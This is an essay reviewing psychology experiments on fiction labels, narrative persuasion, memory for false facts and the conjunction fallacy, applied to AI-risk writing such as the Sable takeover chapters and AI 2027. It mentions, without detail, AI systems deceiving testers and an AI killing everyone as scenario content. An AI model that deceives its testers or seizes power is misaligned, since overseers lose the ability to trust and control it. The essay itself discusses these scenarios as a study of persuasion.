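Some studies have found that labeling a story as fact or fiction affects how readers respond to it. *Amazing but true* (2014) reports that readers preferred stories presented as nonfiction, but also preferred stories written like fiction. The results also suggest that readers rely more on factual stories to update their picture of reality. A true story told like a novel would satisfy both preferences, but writers can't tell a true story about a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

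Sheila Murphy, a communication researcher at the University of Southern California, found that the effect of a label differed between men and women. Men tended to discount a portrayal of a woman that went against stereotype if they believed it was fictitious, while women were more likely to dismiss a fictitious portrayal that fitted the stereotype. But a stereotypical portrayal made men equally harsh whether they thought it was fact or fiction.

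One explanation is that people dismiss a story as fiction when they would rather not believe it, but disregard the label when the story suits them. If so, averaging over everyone could hide a real effect of the label on sceptics. Murphy's results suggest this explanation but are not a direct test of it, because sex is only a rough guide to what someone already believes.

In *Does believing something to be fiction allow a form of moral licencing* (2023), Thompson, Teasdale and colleagues used film instead of print. Participants watched 25 minutes of a real police interview in which Russell Williams, a senior Canadian air force officer, gradually confesses to murder. The researchers told some participants that the interview was real and others that it came from a web series with improvising actors, and they supplied a list of credits for the series. Both groups were equally absorbed, but those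 who believed it was acted empathised more with the killer.

The experiment also shows how hard it is to make people believe a fiction label. Of the 79 people who were told that the interview was acted, 37 suspected that it was real, and the researchers analysed them separately. Even the other 42 rated the interview, on average, only about halfway between completely real and completely fictional. Because the doubters were removed, the remaining groups may have differed in more than the label, as with Green and Brock's forgetful students. Still, the result suggests that a label can change a viewer's moral response without changing how absorbing a film is.

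Labels also mattered in advertising. *Narrativas persuasivas* (Pedro, 2025), a Portuguese master's thesis, adapted Appel and Maleckar's three labels to a story containing comments about a product. Among 365 university students, the labels affected attitudes to the brand and intentions to buy, but not how strongly they identified with the main character. People may pay more attention to whether a story is true when someone is trying to sell them something. A book that openly tries to convince its readers may be closer to that situation than to a short story about a murder.

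A fact label can also make some people more critical of what they hear or read. In two experiments with 392 students, Green, Garst and colleagues (2006), in *Fact versus fiction labeling*, presented a speech with strong or weak arguments as either a real event or a dramatic creation. Students who do not much enjoy thinking examined the speech more critically when they believed it was real. Students who enjoy thinking examined it critically under both labels, and so did everyone when the researchers made the topic personally relevant. Overall, the fact label did not make the speech more persuasive.

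So a fiction label might lead some readers to accept a weak argument they would have questioned in an essay. But an author with good arguments has little reason to want this, and readers who believe AI could kill them have a strong personal reason to examine the argument whatever its label.

### False facts learned from stories

Memory researchers have instead put mistakes into stories. In *Learning Facts from Fiction* (2003), Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger had people read short stories containing true and false claims about the world. For example, a character might remark in passing that the Atlantic is the largest ocean. Participants later took a general knowledge test.

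People who had read a mistake in a story were more likely to give it as an answer on the test. Reading correct facts in the stories also made them more likely to answer correctly. Many readers came to think they had known the stories' "facts" before the experiment. This makes such mistakes hard to correct, because these readers have no reason to suspect the story.

Other researchers have repeated the basic finding many times, including with facts that readers probably knew beforehand. In *Learning Errors from Fiction* (2006), Marsh and Lisa Fazio warned readers that the stories contained errors, but the readers relied on the stories just as much. Asking readers to press a key whenever they noticed an error reduced this reliance but did not eliminate it. Two years later, Fazio and Marsh found that readers learned more of the errors when the stories were presented more slowly, even though the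 slower pace should have given them more time to notice mistakes.

These experiments show that people do not keep what they read in fiction separate from the rest of what they know. They don't show whether a fiction label has an effect, because the researchers did not present the same stories to other readers as fact. They also concern small details that readers have little reason to question. A reader of an AI scenario might easily absorb an incorrect statement about how engineers train a model, but the claim that the model would then kill everyone is the main point of the story, and readers are unlikely to miss it.

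### Does the effect grow with time?

A reader might doubt a story at first because it is fiction, then forget that it is fiction sooner than they forget the story. The reader would then believe the story more without having learned anything new. Psychologists call this a sleeper effect.

Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, tested whether fiction becomes more persuasive after a delay. In their study, 81 people read either a fictional story containing true and false claims about the real world or a control story. The false claims had a large effect on people who answered questions immediately afterwards, and an even larger effect on those who answered two weeks later. Reading the story also made people less certain of their beliefs at first, but their certainty was back to normal after two weeks. They had apparently come to treat the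 false claims as ordinary knowledge.

If the researchers divided people evenly between the two stories and the two times, each group had only about 20 members, so chance could easily account for part of the difference between any two groups. The study also compared different people at the two times, so the increase doesn't show that any one person's belief grew.

The immediate effect of false claims in fiction has replicated well, but the evidence that it grows over time is mixed. Appel and Maleckar cite a 2011 study by Jakob Jensen and colleagues as further evidence that a story's effects may increase with time, while Rahmani and colleagues' review suggests that they usually shrink. But the review covers stories in general, and most stories don't give readers a reason for doubt that they could later forget, so a sleeper effect for openly fictional stories might not show up in it. Still,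 81 people are too few to establish such an effect, and authors have little reason to expect a scenario to become more convincing over time.

### How much the missing difference proves

Green and Brock's four experiments, together with Appel and Maleckar's work, make it unlikely that a fiction label cancels the effect of a realistic story. They don't show that labels have no effect, because they could have missed a moderate reduction.

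In Appel and Maleckar's experiment, 40 people read the story as fiction and 36 read it as nonfiction. The fiction readers were slightly more persuaded, but the groups were so small that the data are also compatible with a fiction label reducing belief by about 0.3 SD. A reduction of that size would be less than a third of the story's effect in this experiment, but larger than the average effect of 0.24 SD that Rahmani and colleagues found for stories. To have a good chance of detecting a reduction of 0.1 SD, an experiment would need about 1,600 people for each label.

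The choice of stories is a more serious problem, because everyone already knows that murders happen, whereas some readers doubt that an AI takeover is possible. A true account of a takeover would prove to them that it is, which an invented one could not do, so labeling a takeover story as fact or fiction should matter more than it did for "Murder at the Mall".

However, no author could honestly present a story about future AI as a true account, because the events have not happened. A more realistic comparison would be, for example, between an invented future presented as "one scenario", as in the Sable chapters, and one presented as a forecast, as in *AI 2027*. A forecast is meant to be accurate about the future, so it is neither a report nor a short story. None of these experiments used such a label.

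The studies also measured a narrow range of outcomes. Appel and Maleckar asked students how much they would trust different kinds of sources in general, but did not ask the people who read "Murder at the Mall" what they thought of its author. A story exposed as a lie could still change readers' beliefs while ruining its author's reputation, and a scale measuring beliefs about psychiatric patients would not detect that damage. The damage could outweigh any persuasive benefit of the story if the author wants readers to accept the rest of a long argument.

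### A labelled scenario and an unlabelled scene

None of these experiments used a story about AI, so applying them to the Sable chapters is an inference. The experiments suggest that the heading and Yudkowsky and Soares's disclaimers will not keep the story from affecting readers' estimates of the risk. Some readers will probably absorb details from the story and later forget where they learned them. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have reason to check the technical details in those chapters as carefully as those in the rest of the book.

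The fiction label probably protects the authors from the penalty for deception. A reader who finds the scenario far-fetched can call it bad fiction but can't accuse the authors of passing it off as fact. If Murphy's pattern extends to AI, the label may also give sceptics an easy way to dismiss the chapters, which would limit the story's influence on them without necessarily making them trust the argument less.

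When a documentary cuts from an interview to an acted scene without a caption, many viewers will recognise the actors or the scripted dialogue. The missing caption probably changes little for them, because they see the scene as ordinary fiction. Others may take the scene for real footage and learn later that it was staged. They are more like the people who read the fake story, although a filmmaker who leaves out a caption has not told an outright lie.

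Appel and Maleckar's participants also knew about the lie before they started reading, which made them less absorbed, whereas a deceived viewer learns the truth only after the scene has had its effect. As Appel and Maleckar note, other experiments have found that false information keeps influencing people's judgements after they learn that it is false. So a viewer who feels tricked might keep some of the fear that the scene produced and stop trusting the filmmaker, including in the interviews, where the real evidence is. A caption identifying the scene as fiction would reduce that danger and, judging by the experiments with honest fiction labels, would probably weaken the scene only a little.

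## Experiments that put facts and a story in one work

Most of the experiments so far tested a story on its own. A book such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives readers both a story and reasons, and the story may change how carefully they weigh the reasons. To test this, researchers have to give everyone the same facts but put a story around them for only some readers. Few have done this, and the clearest example is an experiment about a mobile phone.

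### A phone that survives a fall

*Strategic Storytelling* (Krause and Rucker, 2020) reports three experiments on when facts persuade better inside a story than alone. In the first, 397 American adults judged an invented phone brand called Moonstone. Half read only facts about the phone, and the other half read a story containing those facts. Krause and Rucker also varied how impressive the facts were. For example, the phone could survive a fall of up to 30 feet in the strong version and up to 3 feet in the weak version.

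People found weak facts more persuasive inside the story and strong facts more persuasive alone. A second experiment, with 389 adults, gave the same pattern, as did a third, in which 293 people came to a laboratory and read about an invented flu medicine. In the third, the researchers looked at whether people would give an email address to learn more, which is slightly closer to behaviour than stating an opinion.

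The usual explanation is that stories persuade because absorbed readers produce fewer counterarguments. Krause and Rucker think that stories also make people consider the facts less altogether, whether those facts are weak or strong. Someone who is following a character doesn't stop to notice that almost any phone survives a three-foot drop, or that surviving a thirty-foot drop is remarkable.

This may help explain why the meta-analyses found that, on average, stories changed beliefs barely more than plain messages did. If some of the pooled messages contained strong facts and others weak ones, the gains and losses could partly cancel out.

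### What this predicts for an argument about AI

Suppose that a strong argument about AI risk, read alone, raises readers' estimates of the danger by 10 points on a 100-point scale, while a weak argument lowers them by 4 because readers mostly think of objections. Suppose also that putting either argument inside a story halves the attention readers give it, and so halves its effect, but adds 2 points by making the danger easy to picture. The strong argument then raises estimates by 7 points, 3 fewer than it did alone. The weak argument leaves estimates unchanged, which is 4 points higher than without the story.

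These numbers are invented, and a more gripping story could change the first result. If the story added 6 points by itself, the strong argument would end up at 11, slightly better than it did alone. A story helps a strong argument only if it persuades enough by itself to make up for the attention it takes from the argument. It helps a weak argument much more easily, because a weak argument is more persuasive when the audience pays less attention to it.

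On this account, a writer who has a well-documented case of an AI system deceiving its testers should describe it plainly, but one who has only a loose analogy would do better to dramatize it. That is awkward advice for anyone who wants readers to form accurate beliefs, because it means that stories add the most persuasive force to the weakest arguments.

The phone results are hard to apply to AI because people disagree about which arguments for AI risk are strong, whereas nearly everyone agrees that surviving a thirty-foot fall is better than surviving a three-foot one. Collier found the book's arguments unsound, while many people in Soares's audience at Harvard raised their estimates after hearing him. If a story's effect depends on how strong the argument seems to each reader, the same story could make the case less persuasive to readers the argument would have convinced and more persuasive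 to those who would have found fault with it.

That would mean the Sable chapters persuade sceptics most. But the effect depends on sceptics being absorbed enough in the story to stop arguing with it, and they have much more reason to disbelieve a story about an AI killing everyone than one about a phone.

### Where the argument sits

Krause and Rucker put their facts inside the story. Yudkowsky and Soares make most of their case before Sable appears, so readers can give the case their full attention, and the story can later distract them only from what they remember of it. The prediction applies more directly to *AI 2027*, which presents its reasons and events together, and to documentaries that keep cutting between experts and actors.

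A story may not have to distract people from the arguments in it. *Fact versus Fiction* (Krause-Galoni and Rucker, 2024) reports four main experiments and a supplementary one on how advertisements can combine facts with a story. Readers thought more about arguments when they were clustered together than when they were scattered through the story, and clustering did not make readers less absorbed. When the arguments were strong, clustering also made the story more persuasive. A film-maker could apply this by giving one character an uninterrupted minute to explain the problem, instead of spreading the explanation across many lines. However, both versions were stories, so a clustered argument might still do worse in a story than it would alone.

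A story might also help a strong argument by making it easier to follow. *Narratives are Persuasive Because They are Easier to Understand* (2021) reports an experiment in which 554 people found stories easier to process than messages in another form. The idea of a phone falling 30 feet is easy to understand without a story. But many readers struggle to follow an argument about how training might give an AI goals that its makers never intended, and an argument they can't follow won't persuade them, however good it is. By making that argument easier to follow, the Sable chapters could make up for some of the attention they draw away from it.

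Ecker and colleagues (2020) found no such benefit. In three experiments with 2,279 people, corrections written as stories were no better at correcting false beliefs than plain ones. The researchers kept the information in the two versions as similar as they could. They tested some people straight away and others two days later, in case a story helped people understand a correction at first or remember it afterwards. The third experiment used controversial claims, for which a story might have overcome resistance.

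This large and careful comparison should lower expectations that a story will overcome readers' resistance to a fact. However, the corrections were short, so they gave readers far less to become absorbed in than three chapters do.

### Accurate texts and inaccurate films

Teachers often show feature films alongside textbooks. Butler, Zaromb and colleagues (2009) tested what students remember from this combination in *Using Popular Films to Enhance Classroom Learning*. Students read short, accurate texts about historical topics and, for some topics, also watched a clip of about five minutes from a film such as *Elizabeth* or *The Last Samurai*. Each clip partly agreed with the text and partly contradicted it. In *The Last Samurai*, for instance, American soldiers train the Japanese army to put down a rebellion, but the Japanese actually hired French advisers.

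A week later, the students answered questions about the texts. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Historical movies help students learn*, seeing a correct fact in a film improved recall of it by about 50 percent compared with reading the text alone. But when the film contradicted the text, students often gave the film's version, in some cases as much as half the time, even though they had read the correct one.

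A second experiment with 54 students had the same results. Jarrett (2009) reports in *Movies like Elizabeth I can help students learn history* that students who gave the film's wrong answer were often confident about it, and that some thought they had read it in the text. The students also found a text more interesting if they had seen a clip on the same topic.

The clip repeated the correct fact, which may be why recall improved. A second paragraph of text might have helped as well, so the improvement doesn't show that drama teaches better than plain fact. Repetition is a less likely explanation for the errors, because the extra material made the students' answers worse.

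Butler and colleagues also tried warning the students before each clip. A general warning that popular films can be inaccurate did not prevent the errors. A specific warning, which told students what the film got wrong, worked far better. Butler and colleagues wrote in the paper that it "substantially reduced" the effect, while Butler told the university's news service that it removed the effect completely. According to Scientific American's *We're Only Human*, the specific warning worked because viewers marked the detail as false in memory and could later recall the correct version.

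Specific warnings can also work after people have received misinformation. Higham and colleagues (2017) warned people before a memory test. Telling them that they had received some misinformation did not help, but pointing out which questions it affected eliminated the errors. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, however, people still relied somewhat on information that the researchers had withdrawn, even after a detailed warning and a plausible alternative explanation.

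Yudkowsky and Soares warn readers that their story "isn't a prediction", but this warning covers the whole scenario and doesn't separate details based on current research from those invented for the plot. Judging by the history students, some readers will later remember an invented detail as part of the factual argument. If they repeat it to someone who knows better, the argument will look worse than it is. Notes on particular scenes would probably protect readers better, provided they appeared in the book or on the screen.

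However, the history experiments measured memory, and people can remember a claim without finding it convincing. A reader could recall every step of Sable's plan and still think there is no chance of anything similar happening.

### Actors in place of footage

In an experiment published in 2009, Heather LaMarre and Kristen Landreville had about 97 people watch either *The Triumph of Evil*, a documentary about the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, or *Hotel Rwanda*, a feature film that dramatizes events from it. The two groups differed in their feelings and in how much they learned about the genocide. They did not differ reliably in how engaged they were by the film or in how much their interest in the issue grew.

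So a film with actors may interest people in a real atrocity about as much as a documentary does. But with 97 people, the margin of error is about 0.4 SD, so the experiment could have missed a difference larger than most effects in this field. The two films also differ in script, focus and almost everything else, so an experiment with one film of each kind can't show whether the acting made any difference.

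Gudehus, Anderson and Keller (2010), in *Understanding Hotel Rwanda*, studied what viewers remembered of the film and how they interpreted the genocide. They concluded that viewers' backgrounds and personalities shaped their understanding much more than the film's story and pictures did. That would limit the effect of any film about AI, although people probably have firmer ideas about genocide than about superintelligent machines before they start watching.

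Filming the same words twice is a cleaner way to test an acted scene. In December 2008, researchers did this with a roughly three-and-a-half-minute clip from *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's documentary about climate change. One version showed Gore lecturing. In another, an actor gave the same lecture with the same graphics and camera angles, and a caption introduced him as "Howard Matthews, climate scientist from Harvard University". A third version showed the actor being interviewed in an office, and the last used only his voice over the graphics. The analysis covered 274 American students randomly assigned to the versions.

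The students who saw the invented scientist were about as willing as those who saw Gore to look for more information, discuss it, or try to persuade their friends. The only reliable difference between any two versions was that students who saw Gore were more willing to discuss the information than those who heard the anonymous voice. An actor with a false name and job title can therefore have much the same effect as a real and famous speaker, as long as nobody reveals that he is an actor.

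The experiment doesn't show what happens when viewers know they are watching an actor. The researchers did not report how credible the students found the clip, and they did not include a control group that saw no clip. They also dropped 73 people who left before the end, which could have distorted the comparison if one version bored people more than the others.

Another experiment, with 153 college students, did measure the credibility of television-style news. Some news organisations had begun to add melodramatic animations to their online reports, and critics doubted whether this belonged in journalism. The animations did not change how credible the students found the reports, but adding sound effects to the animations made the reports seem less credible. The students' judgement of a report's credibility also depended on how credible they found the organisation behind it.

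This evidence is among the most relevant because the animation appeared inside a factual report and the students judged the report. It suggests that audiences can tolerate a dramatized scene but rate a work lower when the drama becomes too insistent. If so, ominous music might reduce trust in a documentary about AI more than actors would. One experiment with 153 students can't settle that, and it could easily have missed a small loss of credibility from the animation itself. News animations also usually accompany events that nobody disputes, so their viewers have less reason than viewers of an AI documentary to ask whether the pictures replace missing evidence.

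### *Mermaids: The Body Found*

In May 2012, the American television channel Animal Planet showed about three and a half million viewers what looked like a documentary about the discovery of mermaids. Skeptic's *A Look Back at Discovery's Mermaids Hoaxes* (2015) describes how people introduced as scientists from the US government's National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) told viewers that they had found a mermaid's remains inside a shark. Actors played the scientists, and the evidence was created by scriptwriters and special effects artists.

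The programme did disclose, at the end of the credits, that "certain events in this film are fictional". National Geographic's *Mermaids Embodies the Rotting Carcass of Science TV* points out that some scenes also carried the caption "Dramatic Re-Enactment". That caption may have been worse than none, because "re-enactment" implies that the events happened. Viewers who read it would learn that they were watching actors but could still believe the events were real.

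Little evidence supports the many writers who have since treated the programme as proof that a fake documentary can make people believe almost anything. Nobody seems to have run an experiment on it, or even surveyed a proper sample of its viewers. When a CNN reporter asked the programme's creator how many viewers now believed in mermaids, he guessed that "a fair number" thought them possible. Black (2013), in *Mermaids Return From the Depths of TV's Chum Bucket*, cites posts on Twitter and frustrated emails from friends, and admits that these are anecdotes.

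The most famous evidence that the programme fooled viewers is a government denial. Snopes' *Is This Mermaid TikTok Video Real?* says that the programme fooled so many people that NOAA had to publish a statement that "no evidence of aquatic humanoids has ever been found". But in The Standard's *No evidence of mermaids says US government*, an agency spokeswoman cites at least two people who had written in to ask. Another spokesperson would not confirm that the statement was a response to the programme, according to Live Science's *Mermaids Don't Exist, NOAA Website Notes*. Two letters from an audience of millions don't show how many people believed the programme, since most believers would never think of writing to the government.

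The following year, the Discovery Channel claimed in a similar programme that a giant prehistoric shark might still be alive. Time reported that in a poll after the broadcast, 79 percent of respondents thought the shark still existed and 27 percent thought it was extinct. Those figures add up to 106 percent. The statistician Thomas Lumley dismissed the poll in *Bogus poll on bogus shark documentary* (2013). Even if the figures added up correctly, the poll would be weak evidence of the programme's effect, because it had no comparison group and the people who voted may have been unusually interested in giant sharks.

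The effect on the broadcaster's credibility is just as uncertain. Daniel Loxton, who wrote the account in Skeptic, said that if Discovery announced it had made a sandwich during its "Monster Week", he would wonder whether that was true. But he edits the children's section of a magazine for sceptics, so he may not be typical of the audience. The 2013 sequel drew 3.6 million viewers and set a record for Animal Planet. These ratings don't show that the channel's reputation survived, because people will watch a channel they don't trust, but they do show why a broadcaster might not care about losing that trust.

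The programmes also claimed that powerful naval sonar can harm whales, a plausible danger that had reached the US Supreme Court. Hardly anyone discussed this claim, but it may be the most instructive part of the case for AI risk. Dave Evans, who played the leading scientist, told Loxton that he liked this part. Some viewers may have learned about a real problem from a fake documentary, while others may have dismissed the sonar claim when they found out that the mermaids were invented. An AI documentary with unlabelled acted scenes would run the same risk of having its real claims dismissed, and no one has measured how large that risk is.

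A clip of the mermaid footage also appeared on TikTok years later without the credits that identified it as fiction, and Snopes fact-checked it. A book's chapters are harder to separate from their headings than a film's scenes are from its captions, but anyone can copy a paragraph of a scenario and post it without its heading.

*Fish tales* (Thaler and Shiffman, 2015) uses fake documentaries as a case study in how scientists can answer bad science on social media. It advises scientists to learn the common sources of misinformation in their field beforehand so they can reply quickly. This fits the experiments on specific warnings, since a general reminder not to trust television would probably do little for someone who has just watched a fake documentary in which a scientist describes a dead mermaid.

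### A future with no correct version

Of these researchers, Krause and Rucker came closest to changing only whether a story was present, although adding the story also gave people more to read. The Rwanda experiment compared two different films. The climate film *The Age of Stupid* (2009) sets real footage inside an invented future, but researchers studied it by surveying cinema audiences.

Researchers have registered a more useful design for an experiment on climate change and immigration. They plan to assign 1,200 people at random to five groups: paper only, documentary only, paper then documentary, documentary then paper, or neither. A later survey will check whether any changes last. An experiment on AI risk could use the same groups, with a story about an AI takeover as the documentary and the argument for taking the danger seriously as the paper. It could show what the story adds and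 whether it should come first. The researchers would also need to ask how trustworthy readers found the authors.

The harder problem is that nearly all these experiments tested claims that had a right answer. Historians know who trained the Japanese army, and a test can establish how far a phone can fall. A specific warning works by replacing an error with the truth, which nobody can do for an event that may or may not happen. Writers can say which steps in a scenario they invented and which they consider least likely, but readers then have to adjust a probability, which is more difficult than remembering that the advisers were French.

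Sorting arguments into strong and weak ones is a similar problem. To repeat Krause and Rucker's experiment with AI risk, researchers could first ask people who won't take part in it to rate the arguments. Sceptics would probably rate many of them lower than everyone else would, so the researchers would need separate ratings from sceptics. Otherwise, the "strong" argument would seem weak to sceptics, whose reaction the researchers most want to understand.

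## Experiments on whether a detailed scenario makes an event seem likelier

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people's estimates of an event's probability change after they picture it or are given a more detailed description. In many of these experiments, the estimates rose even though people had seen no new evidence that the event would happen.

### Picturing an outcome

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) reports an experiment with 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election. Some imagined Jimmy Carter winning and others imagined Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season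 were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better season record.

Carroll attributes the effect to the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind. Some students also had to explain the outcome they had imagined, but explaining it made no further difference. If Carroll is right, a story can make an event seem likelier to readers without convincingly explaining why the events in it happen.

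However, Carroll's two groups of students imagined opposite outcomes, so the gap between them combines the effects of both. Someone who reads the Sable chapters imagines only one outcome and should be compared with someone who imagines none. The effect on that reader could be smaller than the gap between Carroll's groups.

Koehler's review of such studies, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), concludes that people who imagine or explain a possibility become more confident that it is true. Koehler's explanation, which differs from Carroll's, is that people doing the task temporarily assume the possibility is true and consider how well it fits the evidence, while neglecting the alternatives. Any task that leads people to think this way should raise their confidence, and following a plot about an AI takeover is probably such a task. The obvious remedy would be to have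 readers imagine a different future as well.

Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely if the event is hard to picture. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985, reprinted 2012), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues found that people who imagined having a disease with easily pictured symptoms thought they were more likely to catch it than people who only read about the symptoms. When the symptoms were hard to picture, imagining them made the disease seem less likely. People apparently took their difficulty as a sign that the event was improbable.

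This gives authors a reason to write a scenario. If a speaker asks an audience to imagine a superintelligent AI taking over without giving details, many may be unable to do it and come away less worried. Yudkowsky and Soares supply those details. But a reader who can't picture their version could react the same way as the people asked to imagine the difficult symptoms.

Most of these experiments told people to imagine something, but ordinary readers receive no such instruction. In the British part of *Promoting Pro-environmental Beliefs and Behaviour* (2025), people played either an interactive story about a future climate or an unrelated game. Of those who played the story, 72 percent said they had imagined their future selves, compared with 49 percent of those who played the other game. The story also made its players sadder and more anxious, but more than a quarter of them did not report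 imagining their future selves.

Whether readers picture a scenario may matter, because imagining seems to affect memory as well as opinion. In *How Self-Relevant Imagination Affects Memory for Behaviour*, Thomas, Hannula and Loftus (2007) had 27 students imagine replacing their caffeinated soft drinks with something else. The students' reported consumption fell from 9.0 drinks a week to 4.9, but soft drink consumption hardly changed among 21 students who imagined replacing cigarettes. When the first group tried to recall their original answers, they gave an average of 6.2. In a second experiment, students who read relevant information without imagining anything also reported drinking less, but they remembered their original answers accurately.

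These students were reporting their soft drink habits, which is very different from estimating the probability of human extinction. The result is still a reason for caution about asking readers whether a scenario changed their minds, because some whose minds it did change may sincerely answer no.

### Adding a cause

The probability that two things are both true can't be higher than the probability that one of them is. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed how often people break this rule, an error they named the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known example, 142 students read about Linda, a 31-year-old philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students then chose whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.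 Eighty-five percent chose the second option, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

The error was hard to remove. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56 percent still chose the one describing a feminist bank teller over the one describing just a bank teller. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 percent still rated the feminist bank teller as more probable.

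Tversky and Kahneman also tested forecasts. In April 1982, half of a group of 245 students estimated the probability that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the following year. The other half estimated the probability that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood that year. In July, they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Again, one group judged an outcome alone and the other judged it together with a possible cause.

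| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Average estimate for the outcome alone | Average estimate for cause and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | The Soviet Union invades Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30 percent | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.22% | 0.36% |

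The group that read about Poland gave an estimate more than three times as high as the other group's, so forecasting experience evidently did little to prevent the effect.

Another problem suggests that a causal link between details matters more than the amount of detail. Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether it was more probable that a man chosen at random from a health survey had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. Fifty-eight percent wrongly chose the second. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two different men in the survey, only 29 percent made the equivalent mistake. A plot consists largely of causal links, so a good story may mislead people about probability more than a long list of facts would.

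The forecasting results have a more charitable explanation, because different people answered the two versions. Someone who had not thought of an earthquake learned from the question that one could cause a flood, and could reasonably raise their estimate of any flood. On this view, the people who saw only the flood made the worse mistake by failing to think of its causes, and a scenario would correct that mistake. This explanation can't account for the answers about Linda, since those students saw both statements side by side.

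A story about AI may teach some readers a way that a computer program could harm people, and may only make that route more vivid for readers who already knew it. Both groups would give higher estimates afterwards. A researcher could learn more by asking readers how likely they think the story's scenario is, and how likely the same outcome is by any route. Anyone who rated the scenario as likelier would have made Tversky and Kahneman's error, even if the story had also taught them something.

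A large replication found the conjunction fallacy for one character description but not for another. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) asked 1,032 people about Linda and about James, a college dropout from a bohemian family. Different groups estimated how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers (9.9 on average) and how many are bank tellers and feminists (18.8). The difference is about 0.5 SD, and rewording the question to remove a possible ambiguity in "and" did not change it. The effect did not appear for James. People estimated that 18.4 of 100 people like him are Republicans and that 15.2 are Republicans and artists.

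Extra detail therefore doesn't always raise an estimate, and its effect may depend on the reader. Ellwood (2021), in *Conspiracy theorists and religious people are more likely to commit a 'conjunction fallacy'*, reports research in which people with stronger conspiracy beliefs made more conjunction errors when the subject was a coronavirus conspiracy. If AI scenarios work in the same way, added detail will mislead sceptics less than readers who already expect disaster. But the finding is a correlation from another subject, and it doesn't show whether detail makes sceptics more doubtful or has no effect on them.

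### One story and many routes

Suppose a story about an AI takeover has five steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story happening is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent, so it probably won't happen even though each step is likely. With ten such steps, the chance would be about 11 percent.

Suppose that AI could cause the same catastrophe in ten independent ways, each with a 3 percent chance. Each has a 97 percent chance of not happening, so the chance that none of them happens is 0.97 to the tenth power, or about 74 percent. That leaves about a 26 percent chance that at least one happens, even though a reader could correctly call each of the ten stories far-fetched.

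These figures are invented, and the second calculation is sensitive to them. If the ten routes all depended on the same condition, they would tend to happen or fail together, and the total would be lower, falling to 3 percent if they always coincided. If they were independent but each had a 0.1 percent chance, the total would be about 1 percent.

A sceptic who multiplies the probabilities of the steps in the Sable story and gets a tiny number has shown only that this particular story is unlikely, which Yudkowsky and Soares already admit. Extinction by some other route could still be likely. The story's vividness is also not evidence of how probable any route is.

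A story can still set a minimum for the probability of its outcome, because an outcome is at least as probable as any one story that ends in it. A reader who accepts five steps at 80 percent each has to put the outcome at 33 percent or more. For a story with dozens of specific details, this minimum is close to zero. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, can show that an outcome is feasible and can set limits on its probability, but they object to using scenarios as the main way of estimating probabilities.

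One of the effects they describe could also lead people to underestimate AI risk. They argue that when people think in scenarios, an outcome reached through a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, seems likelier than an equally probable outcome that could come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. An AI company's plan for controlling its systems is a series of likely steps, so someone who imagines it working may give too little weight to all the small ways it could go wrong.

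Yudkowsky knew this research long before he wrote about Sable. In his essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, he explains that extra details can make an event seem more plausible while making it less probable, and he invites readers to count the details their favourite futurist adds. In another essay, from 2007, he warned against generalising from fictional evidence. When he talked about advanced AI, people would bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* as if those films showed what a real AI would do. But the films aren't evidence about AI, because screenwriters made up what happens in them.

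The Sable chapters don't contradict that warning in principle, because Yudkowsky and Soares rest their case on the arguments and use the story to make the danger feel real. But readers may not be able to keep the two apart. Carroll's students knew they had only imagined an election result, and imagining it still affected their forecasts.

### A forecast written as a story

The AI Futures Project offered *AI 2027* as a best guess, so it can't say that the story isn't a prediction. A column in The Star, *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), calls it "a detailed fictional scenario". The group chose this form because claims about the future are often too vague. It wanted its own claims to be concrete and to include numbers, even though that meant showing only one of many possible futures.

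Concrete claims are easier to check. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project published a review of how its predictions for 2025 had turned out. Its director, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote a scenario in 2021 called *What 2026 Looks Like*. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander writes that someone who missed the date on that post could take it for a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the years that followed. That track record is a better reason to take *AI 2027* seriously than its vividness is, although it consists of one successful scenario, and people tend to forget the ones that failed.

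Kokotajlo introduced *AI 2027* by saying that the team was "highly uncertain" but hoped the story would "rhyme with reality". The AI Futures Project also runs role-playing exercises based on the forecast. They start in April 2027, when a company in the story has just built a superhuman coder, because the project says this is the last point in the scenario that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. The two endings come later, so the most dramatic events, which readers probably remember best, are among those the forecasters trust least.

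A story can't easily express a change in a forecast, as the date in the title of AI 2027 shows. When the team began writing, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median forecast, so he thought earlier and later dates equally likely. He moved it to 2028 before they finished, but the team kept 2027 because changing a nearly complete draft would have been a lot of work and the others also considered 2027 plausible. In a table of probabilities, they could have made the same change by editing a few numbers.

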